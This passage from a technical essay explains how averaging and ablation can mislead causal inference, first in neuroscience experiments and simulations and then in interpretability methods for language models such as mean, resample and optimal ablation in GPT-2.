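Oldenburg, Hendricks and colleagues (2024), in *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex*, used more precise light to activate ten chosen neurons at a time in mouse V1. They tested 160 such groups in 13 mice as the animals looked at a grey screen. They measured other neurons' responses using a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active. They excluded neurons close enough to a target for stray light to reach them.

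On average, the brightness of the other neurons fell by 1.1 per cent of its baseline, but only 5.6 per cent of them were significantly suppressed, and 2.3 per cent were significantly activated. Distance from a target explained part of the difference. Brightness rose by an average of 4.4 per cent within 0.03 mm of a target and fell by 1.3 per cent between 0.05 and 0.15 mm away.

The overall average therefore depends on how many near and distant neurons the microscope captures. If every neuron lay in one zone or the other, the average would be negative when fewer than about 23 per cent were in the near zone and positive when more were. Tightly packed groups of targets also suppressed their surroundings more than scattered groups did, so stimulating the same number of neurons could have different effects.

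Oldenburg and colleagues divided about 100 pulses of light among 3, 10 or 33 neurons and found no significant difference in mean suppression. But the results varied three times as much between groups of 3 as between groups of 33, so an average over many small groups would poorly predict the result for another.

Silencing neurons can have equally uneven effects. In *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals*, researchers used light to suppress excitatory neurons in V1 while monkeys tried to detect faint patterns. Firing at the lit site fell by only about 25 per cent. The researchers then recorded about 0.3 mm away and found 214 neurons or small clusters whose firing changed. They fell into four groups:

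| Response about 0.3 mm from the light | Share |
|---|---|
| Less firing at all contrasts | 42.5% |
| More at low contrast, less at high | 28.5% |
| Less at low contrast, more at high | 20.1% |
| More at all contrasts | 8.9% |

These changes began about 93 milliseconds after the light came on, compared with 31 milliseconds at the lit site. The delay suggests that they spread through the network, because stray light would have acted sooner.

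The monkeys became consistently worse at the task only when activity fell both at the lit site and around it. The effects on behaviour were mixed when the surrounding neurons had mixed responses. The researchers didn't control which pattern occurred, so other differences between sessions could have contributed. Still, if silencing neurons doesn't change behaviour, those neurons may be unimportant, or increased activity nearby may have compensated.

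The effects also depended on what the monkey was seeing. With no pattern on the screen, firing 0.3 mm from the light did not change. *How does the macaque brain detect optogenetic perturbation of inferotemporal neurons?* describes a similar dependence at a later stage of visual processing. Monkeys can learn to report when researchers stimulate neurons there, but their accuracy depends on the image they are viewing and is worst with no image. A blank-screen test could therefore greatly underestimate what the same stimulation does while the animal is looking at something.

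### Amygdala neurons with opposite effects

In the visual cortex, an experimenter can at least look for a patch of neurons with similar preferences. But the basolateral amygdala, a region deep in the brain that helps animals learn what is rewarding or dangerous, contains neurons with opposite effects on behaviour. Stimulating its connections to the nucleus accumbens can make animals seek rewards, while stimulating its connections to the central amygdala, the hippocampus or the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis can make them fearful (summarised in Amaya, He and colleagues, 2026, *Basolateral amygdala neurons await oscillatory recruitment into valence-relevant ensembles*). An electrode that drove both kinds of neuron would produce a mixture of the two effects, which could be weak even if each effect were strong on its own.

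In a September 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Amaya and colleagues describe experiments suggesting that the rhythm of stimulation affects which neurons respond. Earlier studies had linked slow rhythms of 2 to 6 cycles per second in this region with fear, and faster ones of 7 to 12 cycles with safety. The researchers imposed rhythms of 4 or 8 cycles per second by stimulating inhibitory neurons, and monitored 275 cells in six mice. They classed 35 cells as preferring the slower rhythm, 72 as preferring the faster one, and 70 as responding to both.

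In another experiment, they labelled neurons by where their fibres led. The slower rhythm activated more of the neurons that project to the BNST, and the faster rhythm activated more of those that project to the nucleus accumbens. The total number of active neurons did not differ significantly between the two rhythms, so a researcher who counted only that total would probably have thought the two treatments equivalent.

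These experiments measured which neurons became active, not whether the mice behaved differently, so the link to fear and safety relies on earlier studies. Each cell received only five stimulations at each frequency, so chance may have made some cells look more selective than they were.

### Steps that average into a ramp

Researchers also average one neuron's activity over repeated trials, because a neuron usually fires only a few times around any event. In The Transmitter's *Averaging is a convenient fiction of neuroscience*, Mark Humphries argues that this can create a pattern that the neuron never produces. His main example comes from monkeys judging the direction of moving dots. In the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which lies beyond MT in the visual pathway, the average firing of some neurons climbs steadily while the monkey watches. According to a well-known theory, these neurons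 add up evidence until they reach a threshold, and then the monkey decides.

A steady climb in a neuron's average firing rate can come from sudden jumps on individual trials. Suppose that on every trial a neuron jumps from 10 to 50 spikes per second, at a moment equally likely to be anywhere in a one-second period. After a quarter of a second it has jumped on a quarter of the trials, so its average rate is 20. The average reaches 30 after half a second and 40 after three-quarters, rising in a straight line even though the neuron fires only at 10 or 50 spikes per second on each trial.

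Some researchers reported that single trials looked like this. Others questioned whether so few spikes are enough to tell a jump from a ramp, and the question remains open. According to Humphries, the activity of some neurons looks more like a jump and that of others more like a ramp, while many neurons don't match the average at all.

The average could still be meaningful if later stages of the brain combine the activity of many neurons. If a hundred neurons jump at different moments within a trial, their total activity will ramp, but if they all jump together, the total will jump too. Averaging over trials gives the same ramp in both cases, so researchers need to record many neurons at the same time to tell the two cases apart.

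Even a real ramp does not show that an area is necessary for the decision. Stimulating LIP can alter monkeys' choices and how long they take, which suggests that its activity can influence a decision. But when Leor Katz and colleagues silenced LIP with a drug in 2016, they found no measurable loss in the monkeys' ability to judge moving dots, whereas silencing MT severely impaired it. Other areas may be able to compensate when LIP is silent, or LIP may mostly reflect decisions that depend on other areas.

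### Holding average firing at a set rate

A few experiments control average firing directly, and these come closest to mean ablation in a neural network. An early version used electrical pulses to hold the firing of neurons in a dish at a target. *Closed-Loop, Multichannel Experimentation Using the Open-Source NeuroRighter Electrophysiology Platform* gives the rule for adjusting the voltage *v* on each electrode:

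new *v* = *v* − *αv*(⟨*f*⟩/*f*\* − 1)

Here ⟨*f*⟩ is the average firing rate of all the recorded neurons over the past two seconds, *f*\* is the target rate, and *α* is a small constant (0.002). If the neurons fire at twice the target rate, the bracket equals 1 and the voltage falls by 0.2 per cent. The system updates the voltage every 10 milliseconds. Only the average enters the formula, so two neurons firing at 0 and 10 spikes per second have the same effect on the voltage as two neurons both firing at 5.

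In *Optogenetic feedback control of neural activity*, Newman, Fong and colleagues (2015) built a more flexible version called the optoclamp. They gave cultured rat neurons two light-sensitive proteins, so that blue light excited the neurons and yellow light suppressed them. A controller compared average firing with the target and adjusted the lights according to the current error and the error accumulated so far. In 71 of 77 one-minute trials, it kept the typical error below 0.5 spikes per second, for targets between 0 and 10. When the researchers replayed the light from a successful trial without feedback, firing drifted away from the target, so holding even a constant average required continual adjustment of the light.

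The optoclamp fixes only the average activity, so everything else can vary. Newman and colleagues held the same culture at a target average using several patterns of light. Irregular pulses made the neurons 18 per cent less synchronised than regular square pulses did, and continuous light made them 41 per cent more synchronised. A neuron that receives these signals might respond quite differently in the two cases, because spikes often have more effect when they arrive together.

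Under the optoclamp, some neurons can still fire more while others fire less, as in the reshuffling example, whereas mean ablation holds each part at its own average.

Controlling average firing is still useful for testing whether the average itself matters. Neurons become more excitable when researchers block the excitatory signals between them for a long time. Newman and colleagues tested whether the drop in firing causes this, as many had assumed. They blocked the signals in four cultures for 24 hours while using light to keep firing at its earlier rate. After they removed the drug, firing still rose to between 21 and 273 per cent above its original level, so the change did not require a fall in average firing. The pattern of firing might still have contributed, because one of the two drugs used also shortened the neurons' bursts of activity, which the light stimulation did not correct.

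The researchers also used the method in anaesthetised rats, controlling the firing of single neurons in the thalamus while moving the animals' whiskers. The average was over time, not over neurons. The light also reached nearby neurons, whose firing the controller did not measure.

### Sudden silencing and permanent damage

In 2015, Timothy Otchy and colleagues found that suddenly silencing a brain area in rats and songbirds disrupted learned skills that largely survived permanent lesions of the same area. If a brain area had one fixed function, silencing it briefly and destroying it should impair the same abilities.

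Recovery can complicate lesion studies in MT too. Newsome and colleagues injected a toxin that destroyed 2 to 3 square millimetres of MT in one monkey. The next day, the monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge their direction on the affected side of its vision. Its judgements on the other side were normal, as was its ability to detect stationary stripes. With daily practice, it recovered completely within a week. Another monkey lost all of MT in one hemisphere, and its deficit was permanent, though smaller after the first week.

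MT would seem more important to a researcher who tested only on the first day than to one who tested a month later. Early testing may exaggerate an area's role because of the distant effects that Grobstein described, while late testing may understate it if other areas have since taken over its function.

An area might also matter only because it keeps other areas active. Newsome and colleagues considered the possibility that MT provides a steady, unspecific drive to another area that judges motion. Like zero ablation, a lesion would remove this constant drive together with any information about direction. Holding MT neurons at their usual average would remove only the information. Without a way to do this, the researchers relied on other evidence. In 76 per cent of the 60 neurons they recorded, sensitivity to direction was within a factor of two of the monkey's own. Stimulating MT also biased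 choices towards particular directions, which an unspecific drive would not explain.

### Activity the brain does not normally produce

In a 2017 paper, Mehrdad Jazayeri and Arash Afraz warned that interventions can produce combinations of neural activity that never occur naturally. Jazayeri explains the argument in the Simons Foundation interview *In Search of the Cogwheels of the Brain*. If neuron A is normally quiet whenever neuron B is active, and an experimenter makes both fire together, any resulting behaviour is hard to interpret, even if each neuron fires at a normal rate.

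The activity of 100 neurons is a point in a space with 100 dimensions, one for each neuron's firing rate. Because neurons influence one another, natural activity usually stays within a small part of that space, which researchers loosely call the intrinsic manifold. Jazayeri argues that the further an intervention moves activity from this manifold, the weaker the conclusions it supports. For example, if 100 neurons work together, turning off 10 of them may create a state that never arises in normal behaviour. The same problem arises when researchers replace activity in artificial networks with averages.

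He recommends recording the neurons' normal activity before intervening, then checking whether the intervention has the effect that a simple hypothesis predicts. If it does, the experimenter has probably acted on a working part of the system, which he compares to a cogwheel in a clock. If the animal does something strange, the intervention may have affected only a fragment of a working part.

The MT experiment did well by this standard. Driving a cluster of neurons with 200 electrical pulses per second is unnatural, but Salzman, Britten and Newsome had measured the neurons' preferred direction beforehand. Where stimulation had a significant effect, it nearly always pushed the monkeys' choices toward that direction. Unnatural activity can therefore support a causal conclusion if the neurons are alike in the respect that matters and the experimenter has predicted the result.

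## Simulations that replace varied neurons with average ones

A simulation stores every neuron's properties exactly, so a researcher can replace them with the group's average, run the model again and compare the two results. Any difference must come from the averaging. Nobody can do this experiment in a living brain, because nobody knows every neuron's properties. Simulations can show how averaging misleads people who study real brains, but not how often it does.

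### An average neuron unlike the neurons it came from

A neuron's membrane contains channels that let charged atoms such as sodium and potassium through. A channel type's maximal conductance measures how easily current flows when all channels of that type are open. Researchers who build a model neuron often measure these conductances in several animals and use the averages. *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model* (Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues, 2002) tested whether this works.

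They began with a neuron from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of nerve cells that controls a crab's stomach. Each type of neuron in it has a characteristic firing pattern. But when the researchers measured three potassium conductances in the same neuron from 22 preparations, each conductance varied about three- to fourfold. To imitate this variation, they built 2,000 model neurons, each with random values for five conductances. In 164 of them, the voltage repeatedly rose slowly and the neuron fired a single spike at the peak. They then built another model with the average conductances of those 164, and it fired three spikes at each peak.

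All 164 neurons in the group fired one spike, but a model with their average conductances fired three. The mismatch therefore did not depend on differences in the neurons' behaviour. Small adjustments to the average didn't help much. Of 500 further models with conductances within about one standard deviation of the mean, only 28 per cent fired a single spike.

Two of the five conductances explain the failure. To fire a second spike, a neuron needs enough sodium current to start it, and enough of one kind of potassium current to bring the voltage back down after the first. A neuron that lacks either will stop at one:

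| | Low potassium | High potassium |
|---|---|---|
| **High sodium** | One spike | Several spikes |
| **Low sodium** | One spike | One spike |

The one-spike neurons therefore fill an L-shaped region, and their average can fall outside the L, in the top right corner. For example, one of the 164 had a sodium conductance of 400 and a potassium conductance of 20 (in millisiemens per square centimetre), and another had 50 and 100. A neuron halfway between them would have 225 and 60. Golowasch and colleagues show a model neuron with almost exactly these values that fired more than one spike, although its other conductances were different too.

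If a region has no such dent, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, the mean must also lie inside it. Averaging did work for the neurons that fired several spikes. For instance, the average of the two-spike neurons fired two spikes. Looking at each conductance separately would not have revealed the problem, because both were usually low and neither fell into two distinct groups. The L appears only when researchers measure both conductances in the same cell and plot one against the other, which is harder to do in real tissue.

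Golowasch and colleagues didn't know how often averaging fails in real nervous systems. They suspected that modellers who have to fine-tune a model to make it work may sometimes be correcting for a bad average rather than for measurement error. Their own models can't settle this, because the researchers chose each conductance independently, whereas conductances in real neurons are often correlated.

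### Crabs that differ only when heated

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) questioned the many laboratory methods that treat differences between animals as noise. They searched for model networks of three neurons whose rhythms fell within the range they had recorded from 99 lobsters. Models like theirs can produce similar rhythms from quite different combinations of neurons and connections.

Eve Marder, who worked on both studies, describes later experiments on crabs in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (Marder, 2023). She and her colleagues measured conductances and channel gene activity, and found that each measure varied two- to sixfold between animals. They then warmed the crabs' stomach ganglia to see whether such different circuits would respond alike. In nearly every crab, warming from 7°C to 23°C sped up the rhythm without changing its pattern.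 At higher temperatures, the rhythm broke down in a different way in each animal.

In Holland's terms, the crabs had similar outcomes under the control condition and different outcomes under treatment. An experimenter who saw only the normal rhythm at 11°C, the laboratory's usual temperature, could reasonably have treated the animals as interchangeable. The year of capture also mattered, as preparations from 2006 and 2016 had lost all activity by 31°C, while those from 2012 and 2021, when the sea was warmer, still had a robust rhythm.

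Marder accepts that averages often describe individuals well. She is more worried about researchers unknowingly pooling distinct groups. For example, if the average across people in a brain-imaging study shows two active areas, some people may have used only one area and the rest only the other.

### Networks of identical neurons

*Reliable Neuronal Systems* (Lengler, Jug and Steger, 2013) applied the same test to whole networks, using simulated populations of a few thousand excitatory and inhibitory neurons. In the varied network, each neuron and connection had properties drawn at random from ranges based on measurements in mammals, and connections sometimes failed to pass on a spike, as real ones do. In the uniform network, all of these properties were set to their means and every connection was reliable. The connection strengths were adjusted so that a spike delivered the same current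 on average in both networks.

When the input spikes arrived independently, the two networks had almost the same average firing rate. Lengler and colleagues expected this, because individual differences tend to cancel out in a population of that size.

They then made some of the input spikes arrive together, within 5 milliseconds. The varied network's firing rate hardly changed, but the uniform network fired more and its rate became more erratic. The difference grew when they chained as many as eight populations, each feeding the next. With a fifth of the input spikes synchronised, the uniform populations became more synchronised at each step, while the varied ones weakened the synchrony and then stayed close to independent firing.

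When a volley of input spikes was spread over 10 to 30 milliseconds, the varied network responded sooner and more strongly than the uniform network, and it needed fewer input spikes to respond at all. Lengler and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the inhibitory neurons. Identical inhibitory neurons tend to react as a group, so they suppress the excitatory neurons too much or too little. When they vary, some react earlier than others, and the inhibition follows the excitation more closely.

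The large rise in synchrony in the uniform network required both removing the differences between neurons and making their connections perfectly reliable. Either change alone raised synchrony only slightly. Variation between neurons doesn't always reduce synchrony, however. In networks with only excitatory neurons, Mejias and Longtin had found that more variation in firing thresholds increased it.

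### Why connections average out and neurons don't

Physicists and neuroscientists often simplify large networks with mean-field theory, which replaces a neuron's thousands of inputs with one signal with the right statistical properties. Tomita and Teramae (2025), in *Dynamical mean-field theory for a highly heterogeneous neural population*, found that this method can absorb differences between connections but not between neurons.

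They were modelling the entorhinal cortex, which links the hippocampus with the rest of the cortex. Some neurons there keep firing for minutes after their input stops. In the model, each neuron *i* has an activity *xᵢ* and a slower internal variable *aᵢ* that sustains it:

change in *xᵢ* = −*xᵢ* + *aᵢ* + Σⱼ *Jᵢⱼφ*(*xⱼ*)

change in *aᵢ* = −*γᵢaᵢ* + *βxᵢ*

Here *Jᵢⱼ* is the strength of the connection from neuron *j*, *φ* converts activity into a firing rate, and *β* is the strength of the feedback. The decay rate *γᵢ* is high in ordinary neurons and low in persistent ones. The connection strengths are random, with mean zero and variance *g*²/*N*, where *N* is the number of neurons and *g* is the overall coupling strength. Activity dies away when *g* is low, but becomes self-sustaining and chaotic when *g* exceeds a critical value.

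Each neuron adds up inputs through thousands of connections. In a large network these sums have the same statistics for every neuron, so one random signal can stand for all of them. The theory works because it keeps the variance of the connections. Replacing each connection with its mean, which is zero, would disconnect the network.

The decay rate *γᵢ*, by contrast, appears once in each neuron's equations and multiplies that neuron's own *aᵢ*. The neuron has no thousands of decay rates to add up. In the mathematics, the connections contribute about *N*² terms, which leave behind a factor common to all neurons, while the decay rates contribute only *N* terms, and each still depends on which neuron it came from. Tomita and Teramae therefore had to keep a separate equation for every neuron. They could average only at a later stage, after working out how strongly each neuron responds at each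 frequency. For the critical coupling *g*꜀ this gives

1/*g*꜀² = average of [*γ*/(*γ* − *β*)]² over all neurons

Suppose *β* is 0.5, and half the neurons have a decay rate of 10 while the other half have a rate of 1. The squared terms are about 1.11 and 4, which average 2.55, so *g*꜀ is about 0.63. If every neuron instead had the mean decay rate of 5.5, *g*꜀ would be about 0.91. At coupling strengths between 0.63 and 0.91, the mixed network stays active, but a network of average neurons goes silent.

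Averaging too early can even make a theory predict an effect in the wrong direction. Muscinelli and colleagues had studied neurons that differ in adaptation, the tendency to respond less as firing continues. They treated these differences as one more random signal, as if they were differences between connections. Their formula implied that more variation would make it easier for the network to stay active. In Tomita and Teramae's simulations, more variation made it harder, as their own theory predicted. Tomita and Teramae tested only some parameter values and don't claim that the two theories always disagree.

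### Stimulating a fifth of the neurons

An average can also mislead when the neurons are identical but the experimenter stimulates only some of them, as usually happens when light-sensitive proteins are used for stimulation. Ebsch and Rosenbaum (2018), in *Imbalanced amplification*, simulated 4,000 excitatory and 1,000 inhibitory neurons with random connections. They added a current to every excitatory neuron in one run and to a random 20 per cent of them in another. In the second run, the stimulated neurons' firing rates rose more than in the first, and the unstimulated excitatory neurons' rates fell.

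As in the models of reshuffling, the extra excitation also drives inhibitory neurons, and here these inhibit stimulated and unstimulated neurons about equally. Let *A* be the increase in firing that the current would cause if the rest of the network didn't react, and let *q* be the fraction of excitatory neurons that receive it. The average increase would then be *qA*, and in a strongly connected network the inhibition cancels nearly all of it. That leaves, approximately,

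stimulated neurons: *A* − *qA* = (1 − *q*)*A*

unstimulated neurons: 0 − *qA* = −*qA*

If *q* is 0.2, the stimulated neurons gain 0.8*A* and the others lose 0.2*A*. The average change over all excitatory neurons is 0.2 × 0.8*A* − 0.8 × 0.2*A* = 0, so the largest effects of the stimulation cancel out in the average. If *q* is 1, these effects vanish and only a smaller increase remains, which the approximation leaves out.

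Ebsch and Rosenbaum confirmed this with a weaker current in a network four times as large:

| Spikes per second | Before | During |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulated excitatory neurons | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| Other excitatory neurons | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| All excitatory neurons | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Inhibitory neurons | 7.8 | 8.0 |

The stimulated neurons nearly doubled their firing, but the overall average barely changed. The model also matches part of an experiment in which Adesnik and Scanziani stimulated the upper layers of mouse cortex. About 23 per cent of the main excitatory neurons there were sensitive to light, and the others fired less during stimulation.

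In the same experiment, a deeper layer that receives input from the stimulated one became more active, even though most neurons in the stimulated layer were suppressed. The model reproduces this if the deeper layer receives input from both stimulated and unstimulated neurons, because the average rate across the two groups rises.

### When the average neuron is good enough

Nicola and Campbell (2013), in *Mean-field models for heterogeneous networks of two-dimensional integrate and fire neurons*, tested when the average can safely replace individual neurons. They simulated 1,000 neurons based on data from the hippocampus, each with a different input current, and compared the network with three mean-field models. The simplest model gave every neuron the mean current, which they describe as common practice. The second kept the full range of currents but used one average for adaptation. The most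 detailed kept the full range and tracked adaptation separately for each current.

The simplest model did well when the neurons fired steadily, even if their currents varied widely. It also did well when the network fired in bursts, as long as the currents varied little and their mean was far above the minimum needed to make a neuron fire. Under those conditions, it was slightly more accurate than the detailed versions.

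It was the least accurate of the three close to that minimum. The parameters that Nicola and Campbell used imply that an isolated neuron needs roughly 1,000 picoamps to fire. If the mean current is 3,000 picoamps with a standard deviation of 500, almost every neuron receives enough. If the mean is 1,200 with a standard deviation of 1,000, the average neuron still receives enough, but about four in ten neurons don't. Only the most detailed model stayed accurate in cases like this. It also reproduced the activity at a still wider spread, where some neurons burst half as often as others.

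The mean-field theory that Ebsch and Rosenbaum started from predicts the average firing rate of each group from the connections between groups. It tends to be accurate when the network is very large, inhibition acts quickly, the predicted rates are all positive, and the network returns to its usual activity after a small disturbance. It also requires that inhibition can cancel the external input to every group. Partial stimulation breaks this condition if the researcher treats stimulated and unstimulated neurons as separate groups, because both receive the same inhibition but different external input. The theory again predicts the average rate of the excitatory neurons well if they are all treated as one group.

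### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

Simulations can also test the logic of lesion studies. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so the researchers could check whether each method's results were correct.

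The simulated chip had 3,510 transistors, the switches that carry out its calculations. The researchers removed one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining transistors, about 385, were each necessary for only one or two games.

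Each transistor helps with some simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, and is not specific to any game. If only *Donkey Kong* needs a particular transistor, that is because the other games don't use its operation while starting up. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude, by the usual reasoning, that it is a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

The measurements were correct. The chip is deterministic, the researchers removed each transistor cleanly, and *Donkey Kong* couldn't start without certain ones. The mistake is to conclude that a transistor is specifically for *Donkey Kong* because the game can't start without it. More precise removal or repeated tests wouldn't fix that inference, and averaging over the three games would hide even the fact that only one of them depends on the transistor. The 1,565 transistors that seemed to do nothing may be essential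 to other software or to later stages of the same games.

A brain has far more parts than a chip and can often reorganise after damage, so losing one neuron rarely matters as much as losing one transistor. Small nervous systems have exceptions, such as a fly neuron whose loss clearly changes behaviour. Jonas and Kording accept that we should be cautious about generalising from processors to brains, but they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on a brain.

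They suggest that removing transistors would have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as the same sum at every step. A transistor whose removal made the sum wrong would then have been involved in addition in some way. But starting a game involves many operations at once, as do most of the tasks that neuroscientists give to animals and people.

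## Mean ablation in neural networks

When an experimenter disables part of a neural network, later parts still take input from it, so the experimenter must choose values to replace its output. Mean ablation uses the part's average activation. Which parts seem to matter can depend on which inputs go into that average, and on whether the experimenter uses an average at all.

### The procedure

A language model splits text into word-pieces and computes an activation for each one, so an attention head has a separate output at every position in the text. Mean ablation of a head takes five steps:

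1. Choose a reference distribution, such as 500 sentences like those in the test.
2. Run the intact network on each reference text *x*′ and record the head's output *aₜ*(*x*′) at each position *t*. Average these outputs position by position to get *μₜ*.
3. Run the network on a test text *x*, but replace the head's output *aₜ*(*x*) with *μₜ* at every position.
4. Let all the later parts of the network compute their outputs from the altered values.
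5. Repeat this for every test text and subtract the altered network's score from the intact network's score.

*Thinking Sparks!* describes the same procedure for sets of heads, replacing each head's output with that head's average. Each output is a list of numbers, so *μₜ* is a list too.

Averaging by position makes sense only if a position has a similar role in every text. If the fifth word is a name in one sentence and a verb in another, *μ*₅ mixes the head's responses to both. Some researchers also average over positions and use the same value at every position, which removes any differences in response between positions.

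### What each replacement removes

As described earlier, an activation can be written as a mean plus a deviation, *a*(*x*) = *μ* + *δ*(*x*). Mean ablation removes only the deviation, and zero ablation removes both terms. In a simple case, we can calculate how much difference this makes. Suppose the network adds the activation directly to its output, and the experimenter scores each replacement by the squared change in that output. The average changes are

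zero ablation: *μ*² + Var(*a*)

mean ablation: Var(*a*)

resample ablation: 2Var(*a*)

Resampling has twice the effect of mean ablation because both the original activation and its replacement vary. For the activations 2, 4 and 9 used earlier, the effect is about 33.7 for zero ablation, 8.7 for mean ablation and 17.3 for resampling.

A part that always produces 5 would score 25 under zero ablation and 0 under the other two. It carries no information about the input, but later parts may still depend on receiving that 5, just as another brain area might depend on a steady drive from MT.

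Real networks are more complicated, but the formulas explain some of the results below. In particular, zero and mean ablation should give nearly the same result when *μ* is close to zero.

### Averages over matched sentences

In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues compared fixing units in image classifiers at zero with fixing them at their mean, and found that zero did less damage. Li and Janson point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that there is still no agreed method for replacing activity.

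In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues used a more specific average to isolate a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. They studied indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". The right answer is "John", the indirect object of "gave". One way to find it is to notice which name appears twice and choose the other.

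For their reference distribution, Wang and colleagues kept the sentence template, including the position of every word, and replaced the names with random ones, all different. One such sentence is "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave the apple to". Because no name repeats, the sentence no longer indicates which of the first two names is correct.

An average over such sentences contains a good deal of context. Suppose a head's output at the last word averages 1 over ordinary text and 6 over sentences with this template, and that it is 7 on one test sentence. We can split the 7 into three parts:

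7 = 1 + (6 − 1) + (7 − 6)

The 1 is what the head produces on average whatever the text. The 5 is its response to this kind of sentence, which might make the model more likely to predict a name. Only the last 1 depends on the particular names. Each replacement removes a different amount:

| Replacement | Amount removed |
|---|---|
| Zero | 7 |
| Mean over ordinary text | 6 |
| Mean over sentences with the same template | 1 |

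The template mean suits Wang and colleagues' question of how the model chooses between the names. They could replace the activity of heads outside their proposed circuit with means and check whether the remaining heads still favoured the right name. If they had used zeros, the model might have failed for a less interesting reason, such as no longer predicting a name at all.

Taking the mean from matched sentences limits the claim, because a head that helps the model predict a name, but not which name, will look unimportant. The resulting circuit explains only how the model selects between names in sentences like these, when the means supply what the sentences have in common. A separate test is needed to show whether the same heads do this in differently worded sentences.

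### The case for random replacements

Some researchers prefer resample ablation to any kind of mean ablation. They use it in causal scrubbing, a method that tests a hypothesis about a network by swapping in activations from inputs that should be equivalent under that hypothesis. If a head is irrelevant to a task, replacing its activation with one from another input should not affect performance. Resampling tests this directly, while mean ablation tests only whether the network can still perform the task when the head's output is constant.

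Mean ablation and resample ablation can give different results when a network has a backup. Suppose head B normally does some job, and head C does it instead whenever B's output is flat. Mean ablation flattens B's output, so C takes over, the score hardly changes, and B looks irrelevant. With resample ablation, B's output still varies as usual but no longer matches the input, so C stays inactive and the score falls.

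Replacing activity with its mean can also shift all of a network's outputs in one direction. For example, setting one part of a house-price model to its mean might raise every estimate by £10,000 because of how later parts respond to that value. Ablation would then improve the estimates for houses the model usually undervalues and worsen them for houses it overvalues. Neither result would show that the part carries information about those houses.

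Another objection is that a part may never produce its mean activity, so the network may have no normal response to it. The same objection applies to replacing activity with zero.

These are good reasons not to conclude from mean ablation alone that a part is unimportant, but they don't show that resampling measures importance better. Resampling removes information about the current input and also adds information about another input, and the added information can do more harm than the removal. Zero ablation tests whether the network depends on the part's whole output, mean ablation tests whether it depends on how that output varies across inputs, and resampling tests whether the variation has to match the current input.

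### Missing and misleading information

Li and Janson call these two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the activation's information about the input. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so the network treats the input as a different one or receives conflicting signals.

The indirect-object task makes it possible to put numbers on the distinction. Suppose that one head alone determines which of the two names the model favours, and that the model normally gives the right name a probability of 0.95 and the wrong one 0.05. Language models are usually scored by their loss, which for a single answer is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the right answer. A confident mistake therefore costs much more than an even guess:

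| Value written into the head | Probability of the right name | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Its own activation | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| A value that favours neither name | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| A value from a random sentence | 0.95 or 0.05, equally often | 1.52 |
| A value from a sentence with the opposite answer | 0.05 | 3.00 |

Deleting the information raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.69. Spoofing causes the further increases to 1.52 under resampling and 3.00 in the last row. Accuracy would not distinguish the second and third rows, because the model would pick the right name about half the time in both.

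The mean might favour neither name, but nothing guarantees this. Li and Janson therefore propose optimal ablation, which searches for the constant that does least damage:

*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises E[*L*(*M*(*x*, *a*), *M*(*x*))]

Here *M*(*x*) is the intact network's prediction on input *x*, *M*(*x*, *a*) is its prediction with the part set to *a*, and *L* measures how far apart the two predictions are. E is the average over the task's inputs. In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it in small steps that reduce the loss.

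No replacement chosen without regard to the input can give a lower average loss than the best constant. If the replacement is picked at random, its average loss is the average of the losses from all the constants that might be picked, which can't be lower than the loss from the best one. This result covers zero, mean and resample ablation.

In the simple case with squared changes, the best constant is the mean. But in the earlier example of a neuron that fires only above a threshold, zero disturbed the neuron less than the mean did. Any other constant below the threshold would work as well as zero, so optimal ablation would use a constant below the threshold.

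Li and Janson compared the methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, ablating one attention head or one block of ordinary neurons at a time. They also used counterfactual ablation, which takes the activation from the same sentence with different names. The first column of figures gives the loss from optimal ablation as a percentage of the loss from each other method, for the median part. The second shows how closely each method's ranking of the parts matched the counterfactual ranking:

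| Replacement | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over the task's sentences | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over sentences with changed names | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical part, replacing its activity with the mean did about three times as much damage as replacing it with the best constant. Resampling did nearly six times as much damage as the best constant, and zero did nine times as much. Resampling did roughly twice as much damage as the mean, which is close to what the simple formulas predict, although medians of ratios are only a rough guide.

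Li and Janson infer that most of the damage measured with the older methods comes from spoofing. This follows from their definition of spoofing as any damage that a better constant would have avoided. Under zero ablation, however, some of that damage may come from removing a constant that later parts of the network depend on. A researcher testing whether the network relies on that constant would want to count that damage.

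Optimal ablation also takes more computation because it needs a separate search for the best constant for each part, and that constant changes when other parts are ablated too. Li and Janson found optimal ablation impractical to combine with methods that build a circuit by testing one connection at a time.

### When the mean is close to zero

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, compared zero and mean ablation in seven language models. They used 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, each set testing one point of English grammar. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. For each grammar point, they used half of the pairs to find the 1 per cent of units (single numbers in the model's running computation) whose values differed most between grammatical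 and ungrammatical sentences. They then ablated those units and tested the model on the other half.

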